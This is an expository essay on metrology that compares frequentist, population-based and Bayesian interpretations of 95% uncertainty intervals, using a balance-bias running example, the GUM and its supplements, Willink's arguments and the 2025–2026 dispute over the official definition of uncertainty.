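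Conrad and colleagues also note that their own definition is odd, because drawing a new true efficiency for each experiment means, in principle, rebuilding the detector every time. In a typical series of experiments, the detector stays the same and the physicists' measurement of its efficiency varies. In preliminary tests of this third arrangement, with a 40% uncertainty in the efficiency and a target of 90%, coverage rose from about 92% to about 94%.

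Repeating the calibration has a useful consequence for the balance. Cowan (2025), in *Errors on Errors*, describes the standard formulation, in which physicists treat their best estimate u of a systematic effect as a random result with a normal distribution around the true effect. Suppose the laboratory weighs a reference mass, obtains an estimate u of the bias with a standard error of 2 milligrams, and subtracts it from the reading. Then

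x − u = θ + b + (random error of x) − b − (random error of u).

The bias b cancels in x − u, and the two random errors have a combined variance of 1² + 2² = 5. If each repetition includes a new calibration, the interval (x − u) ± 4.38 contains the true mass 95% of the time for every value of b. It therefore meets the strict requirement without any bound on the bias.

Laboratories do not usually recalibrate before every weighing. If the technician calibrates in January and uses the same u all year, the calibration error becomes a constant bias, as in Muller's example of the mass standard. The 95% is then a success rate over many years, or over many laboratories that each calibrate once. It is still a real frequency, because the laboratory could repeat the calibration and knows from its data how much the estimate would vary.

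Often there is no calibration to repeat. The slides *Uncertain systematics* note that the estimate "can be a real measurement or just our best guess" based on theory. When it is only a guess, as in Barlow's example of an approximate calculation, the same formula still works, but the ensemble is imaginary. The slides partly address this problem by giving the standard deviation its own relative error. If the 2-milligram figure is uncertain by half, the true spread could easily be 1 milligram or 3, and the success rate of x ± 4.38 could be 99.8% or 83%.

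### Which population?

Even when real data exist on many balances, one balance belongs to many populations, and the biases in those populations can have different standard deviations. The interval x ± 4.38 contains the true value 99.8% of the time if that standard deviation is 1 milligram, 95% if it is 2, and 71% if it is 4.

Suppose that technicians have serviced four-fifths of the balances of one model in the past year. The biases of the serviced balances have a standard deviation of 1 milligram, and those of the rest have a standard deviation of 4 milligrams. The variance over all the balances is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 16 = 4, so the standard deviation is 2 milligrams. A manufacturer that surveyed all the balances without asking about servicing would recommend the half-width of 4.38 milligrams.

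| Population of balances | Standard deviation of bias (mg) | Success rate of x ± 4.38 | Half-width needed for 95% (mg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serviced in the past year | 1 | 99.8% | 2.77 |
| Not serviced | 4 | 71% | 8.08 |
| All balances of this model | 2 | 94% | 4.77 |

The overall rate is 94% rather than 95% because a mixture of two normal distributions is not normal. The manufacturer's interval has nearly the right coverage for the whole population, although its coverage is badly wrong within each part. A laboratory that knows it has neglected its balance can cite the manufacturer's survey to justify reporting x ± 4.38 "at 95%", but its customers would be foolish to rely on that figure.

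A laboratory that tries to solve this by using the narrowest population it has information about has no natural point at which to stop narrowing. It could restrict the population to unserviced balances, then to those in damp rooms, then to those over ten years old, and eventually to this balance alone, which is where the strict reading starts. This balance has a constant bias of 4 milligrams and a success rate of 65%.

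In practice, laboratories narrow the population only as far as their information allows. Two laboratories with identical balances and readings may therefore report different intervals because one has read the service record. Each interval can have the stated success rate over its own population, so a percentage on a certificate means little unless the laboratory also states the population. Eisenhart's requirement that the variations cover the circumstances met in practice rules out populations too narrow for the intended use, but it doesn't single out one population.

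### A hundred results from one laboratory

Choosing the right population does not guarantee that a particular user will see a 95% success rate. A customer who sends one object to each of 100 laboratories can expect about 95 correct intervals, give or take two or three. A customer who sends all 100 objects to one laboratory gets the same bias in every result, so the intervals tend to succeed or fail together, although the expected number of correct ones is still 95. If the laboratories' biases have a standard deviation of 2 milligrams and s = 1, about 70% of laboratories have a long-run success rate above 99%, but 12% have one below 90%, and 3% are wrong more often than right.

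The shared bias matters even more when someone combines the results. Suppose the second customer wants the total mass of the 100 objects. The bias enters the total 100 times with the same sign, so it contributes a standard deviation of 200 milligrams, while the random errors contribute only 10. The correct interval is about ± 392 milligrams. Treating the 100 errors as independent would give a standard deviation of √(100 × 5), or 22 milligrams, and an interval of ± 44 milligrams, which would contain the true total only 17% of the time. INC-1 tells laboratories to take account of covariances, which measure how far errors vary together. A customer can do so only if the certificate states how much of the uncertainty the results share.

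The biscuit factory has the same problem. Willink and White's simplified version leaves it out by giving the weighing errors a single normal distribution with mean zero. Suppose the random error of a weighing has a standard deviation of 1 gram and the biases of different factories' balances have a standard deviation of 2 grams. A manufacturer who wants to accept a packet just under 200 grams only 5% of the time would add a margin of 1.645 × √5, or 3.68 grams. The margin works as intended on average over factories, but an inspector who checks one manufacturer's packets sees only that factory's rate. If the factory's balance reads 4 grams high, 63% of packets just under 200 grams pass, and if the balance is unbiased, about one in 8,500 does.

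Willink treats uncertainty as specific to the observer. His book centres on how "the person for whom a measurement is made" should interpret a 95% interval. On this view, the relevant long run is the series of results that this person will encounter. A buyer who deals with many laboratories will encounter many biases, as will a large laboratory that measures masses, temperatures and voltages with dozens of instruments. A technician who uses one balance every day will encounter only one bias, so the average over the population is of little help.

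Willink connects the issue with the Sleeping Beauty paradox, in which experimenters toss a coin and put a volunteer to sleep. They wake her once if the coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first awakening. Over many runs, half of the tosses are heads, but only a third of the awakenings follow heads. Success rates can likewise depend on whether we count laboratories or certificates. Suppose that, of 1,000 very precise laboratories, 950 are always right and 50 are always wrong. If those 50 are cheap and each issues ten times as many certificates as any other laboratory, 95% of laboratories are reliable but only 66% of certificates are correct. A user who picks a certificate at random is therefore more likely to get a wrong result than one who picks a laboratory at random.

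Making uncertainty specific to the observer gives each observer a meaningful percentage, but it is difficult for a laboratory that prints one number for readers whose circumstances it doesn't know. Willink recommends fitting the statement of uncertainty to the purpose of the measurement. For the balance, the laboratory could report the 1 milligram of random error and the 2 milligrams of shared error separately. A customer with one object can then combine them into x ± 4.38, and a customer adding up 100 objects can calculate ± 392 for the total.

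## Probability as degree of belief about the bias

A technician who uses one balance every day may want to know how likely it is that a particular object's mass lies between two given numbers. Neither frequency interpretation gives this probability. Bayesian statistics does, because it uses probability to measure how strongly a person believes a statement, given what that person knows. A statement about a single balance can therefore have a probability even if nothing can be repeated.

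A metrologist from New Zealand's national measurement laboratory demonstrated the difference with a coin, in a talk to temperature specialists that the BIPM (2014) published. The speaker asked for the probability of heads before tossing the coin, then tossed it again, hid it under a hand and repeated the question. Most people answer 50% both times. In the first case they are uncertain because the coin behaves randomly. In the second the coin already shows heads or tails, and they are uncertain only because they can't see it. A strict frequentist gives a probability only in the first case, while a Bayesian gives one in both.

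Like the covered coin, the bias of a balance already has a value, but the technician can't see it. Grabe used a covered die to argue that a constant error is never a random variable. Bayesians agree that the error isn't random, but they don't think probability requires randomness. In *Meaningful characterisation of perturbative theoretical uncertainties*, the particle physicists Cacciari and Houdeau (2018) call such quantities "uncertain variables", meaning that each has a single value, which is unknown rather than random.

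The two kinds of probability are often equal. In another example from the talk, 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects it in 80% of those who have it but also gives a positive result for 10% of those who don't. Among 10,000 people, 80 of the 100 with the disease test positive, and so do 990 of the 9,900 without it, so about 7.5% of those who test positive have the disease. A frequentist uses that figure to describe the group. A Bayesian also applies it to a single patient who tested positive, if the doctor knows nothing else about the patient. Similarly, a technician who knows only that her balance comes from the collection of laboratories described earlier can take the collection's 95% as her degree of belief that x ± 4.38 milligrams contains the true value. If she then reads the service record, her degree of belief changes, even though the balance is the same.

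### D'Agostini's case against frequencies

The physicist Giulio D'Agostini argued that his colleagues already treated probability as degree of belief without admitting it. His lecture notes *Probability and Measurement Uncertainty in Physics* (1995) list the conflicting advice that textbooks gave on systematic errors: add them to the random errors directly, add the squares, or don't combine them at all. Most physicists added the squares, which D'Agostini thinks was right but not justified by the frequency theory they had learned. Almost all of them also accepted statements such as "there is 90% probability that the top quark's mass is between these values", which that theory rules out because the mass is a constant.

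D'Agostini also considers the frequency definition incomplete. A past frequency gives the probability of the next event only if the conditions stay the same, and someone has to judge whether they will. He therefore treats probability as a judgement and defines it through bets. A person who gives an event probability p is willing to pay p dollars for a ticket that pays one dollar if the event happens. The technician who reports x ± 4.38 "at 95%" would pay 95 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the true mass is in the interval. D'Agostini does not expect anyone to place such bets, and notes that scientific reputation can replace money. The bets make people assess their probabilities honestly. If the bets are also coherent, meaning that a reasonable person could accept them, the probabilities obey the usual mathematical rules.

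In *A Theory of Measurement Uncertainty Based on Conditional Probability*, D'Agostini (1996) supports his view by quoting the official guide, the GUM. He cites clause 3.3.5, on degree of belief, and a statement by the GUM's writers that the 1980 recommendation implicitly takes this view of probability. That statement counts against Willink and White's inference that the GUM's writers understood the recommendation as its drafters did. It doesn't settle Willink and White's other point, which was whether the "event" in clause 3.3.5 concerns the mass or the measurement error.

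The committee was more explicit in Supplement 1. Willink quotes its introduction, where the distribution for a quantity "expresses the state of knowledge about the quantity" and measures degree of belief about its possible values. Kacker and Jones (2003), in *On Use of Bayesian Statistics*, suggest removing the GUM's mixture of frequentist and Bayesian statistics by evaluating Type A components with Bayesian methods too, or by treating the frequentist figures as approximations to the Bayesian ones.

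There are consistent ways to handle systematic errors with frequencies, contrary to D'Agostini's strongest claim. A technician with a reliable bound on the bias can guarantee a minimum success rate, and a manufacturer with a survey of balances can calculate an average one. But neither method gives a probability for one particular balance, and neither is of much use when there is no population to survey and no firm bound.

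### What more readings can and cannot teach

The Bayesian calculation for the balance starts with two distributions of belief. The technician believes that the bias b is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 2 milligrams. About the mass θ she knows so little in advance, compared with what the balance will tell her, that she treats all values as equally likely. Statisticians call these starting distributions priors, and call the second one flat. Bayes' theorem then gives

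p(θ, b | x) ∝ p(x | θ, b) × p(b),

where the first factor on the right is a normal density for x with mean θ + b and standard deviation s. The flat prior for θ is a constant, so it drops out.

For each value of b, the result is a normal distribution for θ, centred on x − b with standard deviation s. The technician doesn't know b, so she averages these distributions, weighting each by her belief in that b. The average is also normal, centred on x, with variance s² + 2². With s = 1, the 95% interval is x ± 4.38 milligrams, the same as before. D'Agostini derives the general formula for an instrument whose zero point is uncertain, and remarks that everyone uses it although "nobody seems to care that it cannot be justified by conventional statistics".

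To find what the readings teach her about the bias, the technician adds up the joint distribution over all values of θ instead:

p(b | x) ∝ p(b) × ∫ p(x | θ, b) dθ = p(b) × 1.

The integral equals 1 whatever the bias is, because for every bias some mass would account for the reading equally well. The experiment therefore doesn't change her belief about b. In the table, a single reading again has a standard deviation of 5 milligrams, and each column gives the standard deviation of her belief about one quantity.

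| Readings | Belief about θ + b (mg) | Belief about b (mg) | Belief about θ (mg) | 95% interval for θ (mg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 5.39 | x ± 10.55 |
| 25 | 1 | 2 | 2.24 | x ± 4.38 |
| 2,500 | 0.1 | 2 | 2.00 | x ± 3.92 |
| 250,000 | 0.01 | 2 | 2.00 | x ± 3.92 |

After 250,000 readings she knows the sum of the mass and the bias almost exactly, but how she divides that sum between the two still depends entirely on what she believed at the start.

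The influence of the prior for the bias never fades, however many readings are taken. This is unusual in Bayesian statistics, where, as the speaker at the 2014 workshop explained, repeated updating with new data usually reduces the influence of a poor prior. Suppose three technicians share the same 250,000 readings, which average 100.004 grams. The first uses the prior above and reports 100.004 grams ± 3.92 milligrams. The second trusts the balance more, gives its bias a standard deviation of 1 milligram, and reports 100.004 grams ± 1.96 milligrams. The third remembers that balances of this make tend to read high, expects a bias of 3 milligrams with a standard deviation of 1 milligram, and reports 100.001 grams ± 1.96 milligrams. More readings will not bring these results closer together. All three technicians calculated correctly, and each can claim 95% for their interval. But if the true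 mass is 100 grams, only the third interval contains it, though the first misses by less than a tenth of a milligram.

Information from outside the readings can change the belief about the bias. Suppose the first technician weighs a reference mass whose value she knows with a standard uncertainty of 0.5 milligrams. Her 2,500 readings average 4 milligrams above the reference value. The prior for θ is no longer flat, so Bayes' theorem now changes her belief about b to a normal distribution centred on 3.76 milligrams with a standard deviation of 0.49. The centre is slightly below 4 because she gives some weight to her earlier belief that large biases are rare. When she next weighs an unknown object with 25 readings, she reports x − 3.76 ± 2.19 milligrams.

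The same theory also applies to several results that share a bias. D'Agostini shows that beliefs about two quantities are correlated if one instrument measured both. For two objects weighed on the running example's balance, with 25 readings each, the correlation is 0.8. The technician knows each mass to within 4.38 milligrams and the difference between them to within 2.77 milligrams, because the unknown bias cancels in the difference.

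The interval x ± 4.38 thus has the same endpoints as the one for the collection of laboratories, but it means something different. It describes a person's opinion at a certain time, which new evidence can change without showing that it was a mistake. D'Agostini illustrates this with the gravitational constant. In 1994 a physicist could look up the accepted value and give a 95% probability that the constant lay in a certain narrow range. Then three laboratories published new measurements that disagreed with the old value and with one another, and the probability for that range fell sharply, although the constant itself had not changed.

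A bad probability claim about a balance's bias is hard to expose, because learning the actual bias doesn't refute the technician's initial degree of belief.

### Errors that nobody can repeat

The Bayesian case is stronger when no population of errors exists, as in Barlow's approximate calculation. Cacciari and Houdeau work out in detail what form a degree of belief about such an error could take.

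Cacciari and Houdeau work in quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds quarks together. Physicists obtain many of its predictions as a sum, c₀ + c₁α + c₂α² and so on, where α measures the strength of the force. Each coefficient is harder to calculate than the one before, so they stop after a few terms. The error is the sum of the terms they leave out. They usually estimate it by redoing the calculation with an arbitrary energy scale set to half and then twice its normal value, and quoting the spread of the results. Cacciari and Houdeau point out that nobody can say whether the resulting band should be called a 68% or a 95% interval. In their view, frequencies can't settle the question because "there is nothing one can 'repeat'".

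Successive coefficients in a series tend to have similar sizes. A Bayesian model can express this pattern through three assumptions. The first is that all the coefficients of a series share an unknown upper limit on their magnitude. The second is that, given this limit, every value up to it is equally likely. The third is that, before anyone has calculated a coefficient, every order of magnitude for the limit is equally likely. Physicists can then estimate the limit roughly from the coefficients they have calculated.

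These assumptions imply that if physicists know n coefficients, and the largest has magnitude M, the probability that the next one is no larger than M in magnitude is n/(n + 1). With three known coefficients, that probability is 75%, and the 95% interval for the fourth runs from −1.71M to 1.71M. With only one known coefficient, the 95% interval for the next runs from −10M to 10M, which is reasonable because one coefficient gives little information about the rest.

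Cacciari and Houdeau claim only that the percentage follows rigorously from their assumptions. They do not claim that the assumptions are strictly true, and they expect that others may disagree with them. Armstrong and Kolesár do something similar with a bound on the bias, but here the judgement sets a whole distribution.

The belief that coefficients have similar sizes comes from experience with many earlier calculations, so one could argue that there is an ensemble after all. Physicists later worked out the next term in some of those calculations, and one could count how often it fell within the predicted interval. That would be a useful test of the model, but one would still have to judge whether a new calculation resembles the old ones. Laboratories face the same difficulty when they choose a population of balances.

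### Where the starting distribution comes from

If probability is a degree of belief, the result depends on whose belief it is. Subjective Bayesians accept this. D'Agostini advises choosing a prior the way a rational person places a bet, trying to minimise the risk of losing, and relying on an expert's guess where general principles don't fit. People with the same information can be expected to reach similar probabilities. D'Agostini calls such agreement "intersubjective" and doesn't think anything more objective is available.

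Objective Bayesians want a rule that assigns one distribution to each state of information, so that two laboratories with the same information must report the same interval. One such rule is to choose, from all the distributions consistent with what is known, the one with the greatest entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If a laboratory knows only that the bias lies between −3 and 3 milligrams, this rule gives the uniform distribution that the GUM recommends for a quantity known only within limits. Another widely used rule, due to the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys, derives the prior from the statistical model of the experiment. The speaker at the 2014 workshop said that Supplement 1 uses Jeffreys' prior for all Type A evaluations.

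D'Agostini rejects the maximum-entropy rule for continuous quantities because a distribution that is uniform in x is not uniform in x². Suppose the only thing known about a cube is that its sides are between 1 and 3 centimetres long. If all lengths are equally likely, the probability that the side is shorter than 2 centimetres is 50%. The area of a face is between 1 and 9 square centimetres, and it is less than 4 when the side is shorter than 2 centimetres. If all areas are equally likely, the probability is 3/8, or 37.5%. The information is the same in both cases, so the rule's answer depends on whether it is applied to length or area.

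The speaker at the workshop had a more practical complaint about Supplement 1. Supplement 1 lets laboratories use what they know when they evaluate a Type B component, but prescribes the uninformative prior for every Type A component, even when that prior is plainly unsuitable. For example, a laboratory that already knows a mass to within 20 parts per million would have to analyse new readings as if it knew nothing about the mass. The speaker described the result as a mixture of the subjective and objective approaches that gives up one of the main advantages of the subjective approach, the ability to include earlier knowledge.

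When the bias b is constant, the choice of its prior matters more than the choice of prior for θ. In the balance example, any prior for θ that spreads over several grams gives practically the same interval as the flat prior, but the readings never correct the prior for b.

### Willink's contradiction

Willink rejects the idea that a probability distribution can encode information. In 2022 he published what he regards as a proof that this idea leads to a contradiction, and in 2024 he restated the proof in reply to a critic.

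Suppose two separate sets of information about the same quantity X lead to two probability densities, f₁(x) and f₂(x). Willink argues that the density for the combined information must be proportional to their product, f₁f₂. Now suppose someone wants to report the logarithm, Y = log X. Converting a density from X to Y multiplies it by dx/dy, which for the natural logarithm equals x. A person who combines first and converts afterwards gets

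f₁f₂ × x,

but a person who converts each density first and then multiplies gets

(f₁ × x)(f₂ × x) = f₁f₂ × x².

Both started with the same information and followed the rules, but they end up with different distributions for Y.

Multiplying densities for X instead of log X can change the result enough to matter. Suppose two sources each give a concentration X a median of 100 units, with log X normally distributed and a standard deviation of 0.5, so that values from about 61 to 165 are within one standard deviation. Multiplying the two densities for log X gives a combined distribution with a median of 100, while multiplying the two densities for X gives one with a median of 88.

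Willink concludes that no set of information corresponds to a unique distribution, and that metrologists must stop assigning distributions to constants. The first conclusion has more support than the second. In Bayes' theorem each density is already the product of a prior π(x) and a likelihood, a function that gives the probability of the evidence for each possible value of X. So f₁ is proportional to πL₁, and f₂ to πL₂. If both start from the same prior and the two pieces of evidence are independent, the product f₁f₂ counts the prior twice. The correct combination is πL₁L₂, or f₁f₂/π. In the conversion to Y, the prior acquires a factor of x just as the other densities do:

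(f₁ × x)(f₂ × x) / (π × x) = (f₁f₂/π) × x.

Combining first and converting afterwards gives the same result, so there is no contradiction. The two answers in the example come from different priors. The median is 88 for someone who starts by treating all values of X as equally likely, and 100 for someone who starts by treating all values of log X that way.

The proof is therefore no objection to people who openly describe their distributions as personal belief, because they have to state a prior anyway. Willink accepts subjective belief as a legitimate meaning of probability. He argues against a third meaning, in which the distribution represents knowledge or information rather than anyone's opinion, and he thinks Supplement 1 uses that meaning.

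The argument has some force against that meaning. If every state of information has its own distribution, then having no information must have one too, and a prior that is flat for X is not flat for log X. An objective Bayesian could avoid this problem by fixing one prior for X permanently and dividing by it. But Jeffreys' rule derives the prior from the model of the experiment, so two kinds of experiment on the same quantity can require different priors, leaving no shared π to divide by.

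The critic, Hening Huang, accepted the mathematics but called the result a paradox. According to Willink, Huang asked which of the two distributions a laboratory should use and chose between them by comparing their entropy. Willink replies that the laboratory should use neither, because both rest on a false premise. Willink adds that Claude Shannon developed the idea of entropy to study the transmission of messages in a discrete alphabet, not the value of a single continuous quantity.

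Entropy is a poor way to choose here. In the concentration example, the two combined distributions have the same entropy on the logarithmic scale, where both are normal with the same standard deviation. On the original scale, the one with a median of 100 has the higher entropy. Entropy can therefore rank them only after someone has chosen a scale, and Huang wanted to use entropy to make that choice.

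Willink also argues that information about an unknown number must be an equality or an inequality, such as 0 ≤ X ≤ 4. Someone who says that X is more likely to be in one part of that range than in another is reporting their own belief. For the balance, a limit of 3 milligrams on the bias would be information, and the uniform distribution between the limits would be opinion. The argument is persuasive for the limits, but its definition of information is too narrow in general. Twenty-five readings on a balance imply no inequality for the mass, because a random error could in principle have any size, yet frequentists and Bayesians both treat the readings as evidence about the mass.

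The proof doesn't affect x ± 4.38, because the two orders of calculation disagree only when the conversion is nonlinear, and here the conversion is linear: the mass is the reading minus the errors. The proof matters for quantities that people report on different scales, such as concentrations and their logarithms.

### The dispute over the official definition

International committees were debating what "uncertainty" should mean at the same time as Willink and Huang were debating distributions. The GUM of 1993 defines measurement uncertainty as a parameter that describes the dispersion of the values "that could reasonably be attributed to the measurand" (the quantity to be measured). The GUM acknowledges in the same section that the word also means doubt, but its formal definition refers to the number.

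In 2023 the joint committee published a new introduction to the guide, known as GUM-1. It describes measurement uncertainty as the doubt about the true value that remains after making a measurement. According to Possolo's *Measurement uncertainty redefined* (2025), this wording first appeared in a 2015 guide for the US standards institute NIST. The working group responsible for the GUM also wanted the new definition in the next edition of the international vocabulary of metrology, but many members of the separate group that writes the vocabulary disagreed. In January 2024 the committee postponed the next draft so that the two groups could seek a consensus, according to JCGM's *27th Meeting* (2025).

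They agreed on ten related entries but not on this one. More than 900 people attended their joint webinar on 2 July 2025. The minutes of the following meeting, JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), give the results of an informal poll. About 450 people answered, and two-thirds of them favoured the new definition. Half also said that they needed more justification before they could form an opinion, which the convenor of the vocabulary group took as a sign that the questions had confused some people. The poll shows considerable support among those who chose to answer, but it is weak evidence about metrologists in general.

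Some members of the vocabulary group felt that the webinar had been one-sided and replied in *What is measurement uncertainty?* (Mari, Brown and colleagues, 2025). They object that the new definition turns a mathematical entity into a psychological one, and ask whether any metrologist would want to write an uncertainty budget as a list of doubts. They accept that judgement plays a part in Type B evaluation, citing clause 3.3.5, but think the clause concerns how people evaluate uncertainty and not what uncertainty is. They agree that "parameter" is too narrow, and propose "mathematical entity" instead.

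This first objection has little effect on practice. A person who thinks of uncertainty as doubt will still express it as a standard deviation or an interval, calculated as before. The new definition doesn't require Bayesian statistics either. A frequentist can have doubts about a mass and describe them by giving the method's success rate.

Mari and colleagues' objection to the phrase "true value" matters more for coverage. They argue that metrologists know the values they measure but not the true value, and that many quantities don't have a single true value. The thickness of a metal sheet, for example, varies from place to place. They prefer a definition that people can accept whether or not they believe in true values.

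All three readings of "95%" depend on a true value, because without one nobody can say whether an interval has succeeded. For a quantity with a range of true values, a laboratory would also have to say whether its interval should contain the whole range or only one value in it. Researchers face the same choice in Imbens and Manski's example of a survey with missing answers. The old definition is more widely acceptable partly because it leaves these matters open.

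The vocabulary group kept the old definition in the draft fourth edition. According to JCGM, it did so by default, because work on further explanation for the metrology community was slow. The draft also compromises on other terms. ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), the version that the standards organisations sent out for voting, now defines measurement error and accuracy in terms of reference values, with true values as one special case. Its introduction explains that this allows for different opinions about true values.

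In January 2026 the joint committee decided to put the draft to a vote and consider only editorial comments. If the members accept it, the vocabulary will keep the old definition until a later edition, while GUM-1, the introduction to the GUM, has the new one. Many people read both documents. In 2025 the website of the International Organization of Legal Metrology recorded 11,241 downloads of GUM-1 and 2,619 of the current vocabulary.

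The ballot at ISO and IEC ran from 21 April to 14 July 2026. No result seems to be public as of early December. The BIPM (2026) lists a meeting of the vocabulary group for 7 to 11 December, and the joint committee meets next on 22 January 2027.

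## Should a belief-based interval be judged by its success rate?

A credible interval does have a success rate, which follows from a short proof, so the disagreement is over which set of cases to use when counting successes. Suppose 100 laboratories each report a mass as x ± 4.38 milligrams and call the interval a 95% degree of belief. An inspector reweighs every object on a far better balance and finds that only 70 of the intervals contain the true mass. The laboratories could reply that each interval correctly described what they believed at the time and that they never promised a success rate, but many metrologists would reject that reply.

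### Coverage averaged over the prior

Imagine drawing a mass θ and a bias b from the same distributions that a technician used as her priors, simulating a reading x from them, and calculating her 95% credible interval C(x). Repeat this many times. Among the draws that produced a particular reading x, the masses follow her posterior distribution, because that is what Bayes' theorem calculates. C(x) contains 95% of that distribution by construction. The overall success rate is therefore

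P(θ in C(x)) = ∫ P(θ in C(x) | x) p(x) dx = ∫ 0.95 p(x) dx = 0.95.

Grouping the same draws by mass and bias instead of by reading gives

P(θ in C(x)) = ∬ coverage(θ, b) p(θ) p(b) dθ db,

where coverage(θ, b) is the conditional coverage at those values. The two expressions are equal, so conditional coverage averaged over the priors is exactly 95%. Heinrich, Blocker and colleagues (2004), in *Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters. 1. Bayesian approach*, state the theorem in this form for particle physicists.

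The theorem does not guarantee a success rate for any particular pair of mass and bias. Suppose the technician weighs objects from a batch whose masses are normally distributed around 100 grams with a standard deviation of 2 milligrams. The bias also has a standard deviation of 2 milligrams, and s = 1. If she uses the batch as her prior for θ, her interval is only ± 2.92 milligrams around a centre that lies between 100 grams and the reading. It contains the true mass 95% of the time, averaged over the whole batch and all balances. But for an object 4 milligrams heavier than 100 grams, on a balance that reads 4 milligrams low, the interval contains the true mass less than 1% of the time. Such combinations are rare, so the average can still be 95%.

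Nobody can draw a value from a flat prior over an infinite range. This doesn't matter for x ± 4.38, because its coverage depends only on the bias, so averaging over the biases is enough. It can matter a great deal in other problems. Heinrich and colleagues call the theorem "of academic rather than practical interest" for a flat prior, because very large values of the unknown quantity dominate the average, while experimenters mostly care about small ones.

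### Simulations with a fixed true value

To test a method's success rate, metrologists usually choose a true value, simulate thousands of readings of it, and count how many of the intervals contain it. Each such test uses a single true value, and the theorem does not predict a 95% success rate for each true value separately.

In 2010 Willink ran such a test for a quantity that cannot be negative, like the mass of a trace of residue. Suppose the balance has no bias, s is 1 milligram, and the technician treats all positive masses as equally likely. She reports the middle 68% of her posterior distribution. If the true mass is 1 milligram, her intervals contain it 79% of the time. The rate falls to 42% at 0.2 milligrams and 9% at 0.1 milligrams, because her interval leaves out the lowest 16% of the distribution and so never reaches down to zero.

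Mana and Palmisano (2014), in *Interval estimations in metrology*, replied by holding the reading fixed and collecting the different true values that could have produced it. The credible interval then contained the true value 68% of the time whatever the reading was, while the success rate of the ordinary frequentist interval, x ± 1, varied with the reading. That interval contains about 49% of the possible masses after a reading of −0.5 milligrams, 81% after a reading of 1 milligram, and none after any reading below −1 milligram, because the whole interval is then negative. Mana and Palmisano conclude that both methods are correct answers to different problems.

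Their simulation in effect assumes a flat prior, although they say it assumes none because a uniform distribution of masses emerges from it. To get the same reading every time, they shift each simulated mass by whatever amount is needed, which treats all masses alike. A laboratory whose residues all weigh less than 0.2 milligrams would have a success rate below 42%, whatever the simulation with a fixed reading gives.

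The most extreme failure comes from Blair Hall's 2008 paper on radio-frequency measurements. Hall studied the magnitude of a reflection coefficient, which indicates how much of a signal a component sends back. The magnitude is √(X₁² + X₂²), where X₁ and X₂ are the coefficient's two parts. According to Willink and White, Hall held both parts at true values close to zero and simulated new readings. The 95% intervals calculated by the method of GUM Supplement 1 missed the true magnitude every time.

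The result is easy to reproduce when the two errors are independent and normal with the same known standard uncertainty u. Supplement 1 assigns each part a normal distribution centred on its reading, works out the distribution of the magnitude, and cuts off 2.5% at each end. The lower end of the interval is 0.225u when both readings are zero and higher for any other readings, so the interval always misses true magnitudes below 0.225u.

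| True magnitude, in units of u | Supplement 1 intervals that contain it |
|---|---|
| below 0.22 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 77% |
| 1 | 91% |
| 5 | 95% |

The intervals fail at the small magnitudes in the top rows, where real components are concentrated because manufacturers try to make the reflection coefficient as close to zero as possible. The average success rate over those components is therefore poor too. The top rows would be the few bad cases that an average allows if the two parts really were spread evenly over a wide area, because small magnitudes would then be rare. That assumption makes a magnitude between u and 2u three times as likely as one below u, since the ring has three times the area of the disc. Hall's case is a stronger objection than a demand for 95% coverage at every value, because it also applies to people who only care about averages.

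Attivissimo, Giaquinto and Savino, in *Some Thoughts About the Frequentist and the Bayesian Approach to Uncertainty*, found the same dependence on the population when they compared estimates rather than intervals. They estimated the square of a voltage that lies between −10 and 10 millivolts, using a reading whose noise has a standard deviation of 1 millivolt. For a reading of 2.5, the frequentist estimate is 2.5² − 1 = 5.25 and the Bayesian estimate is 2.5² + 1 = 7.25. The frequentist estimate had the smaller average squared error when the voltage was fixed at any value between about −6 and 6. Over voltages spread uniformly across the whole range, the Bayesian estimate had the smaller average squared error, 101.9 against 136.6. Its entire advantage comes from voltages near the limits, where it uses the knowledge that larger values are impossible. Attivissimo and colleagues would use it only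 if the voltages really are uniform between exactly those limits.

### Willink's sum of two quantities

The 2014 talk published by the BIPM included another simulation by Willink. It covered one of the simplest combinations of uncertainties, the sum of two quantities, X + Y, each measured several times with random noise of unknown size. Willink held X and Y fixed and simulated new readings for a range of noise levels and numbers of readings.

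The GUM handles this problem with the Welch–Satterthwaite formula, a frequentist approximation that gives the combined uncertainty an effective number of degrees of freedom. That number is 18 when each quantity has ten readings and the noise is equal. Supplement 1 instead gives each quantity a t-distribution and adds the two distributions by random simulation. Its intervals were never narrower than the GUM's, and the GUM's success rate was always closer to 95%. The two methods differed most when the two uncertainties were similar and there were few readings. The difference disappeared when there were many readings or when one uncertainty dominated.

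The failure here is excess coverage. Willink and White work out a related case, in which many quantities contribute to the result and each has only four readings. The Supplement 1 interval is then √3, or about 1.7, times as wide as the GUM's, so it succeeds about 99.9% of the time. A second supplement, for measurements with several outputs, can give even wider intervals. In its example, a laboratory takes six simultaneous readings of a voltage, a current and a phase. The standard uncertainty of the voltage is √5 times the GUM's figure, partly because the laboratory also recorded the other two quantities.

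These results are a problem for anyone who defends the intervals as degrees of belief, because few people become less sure of a voltage when another meter is recording the current at the same time. The extra width comes from a default prior that the supplements prescribe, not from anyone's opinion, so the usual Bayesian reply that an interval need only reflect its author's beliefs does not apply. *An extension to GUM methodology* (2013) makes the related objection that the supplements replace success rate as the goal of uncertainty analysis with a goal that nobody has specified.

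The speaker in 2014 cautioned that the simulation keeps the true values fixed, as frequentists assume, so a frequentist method should do well in it. Bayesians make no claims about coverage in such tests. The speaker also noted that the results apply to Supplement 1, not to Bayesian statistics in general. A subjective Bayesian who has real prior knowledge of a single quantity gets a narrower interval than the frequentist one.

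### Two replies on behalf of Supplement 1

In 2009 Antonio Possolo, Blaza Toman and Tyler Estler replied to critics of Supplement 1. As Stoudt and colleagues summarise it, they argued that the critics were wrong to blame random simulation, which is only a way of calculating. They attributed the problem to how Supplement 1 recommends describing the input quantities, or to how it turns the simulated values into an interval.

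Both explanations fit Hall's case. Someone who knew that manufacturers aim for zero would not start from a distribution spread evenly over the plane. Someone who reported everything from zero up to the 95th percentile, instead of cutting off both ends, would never miss a true magnitude of zero. Either change would repair the results near zero without giving up degrees of belief.

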